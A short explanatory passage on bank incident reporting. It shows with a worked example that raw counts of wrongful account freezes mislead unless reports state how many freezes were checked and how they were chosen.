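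A bank that looks harder for mistakes will find more of them. Suppose one bank checks 500 random freezes and reports 100 wrongful ones, while another of the same size checks 20 and reports four. In both cases, 20% of the checked freezes were wrongful, but the first bank appears 25 times worse because it checked more. Incident reports should therefore include how many cases the bank checked and how it chose them. Otherwise, a bank could improve its public record by checking fewer freezes.
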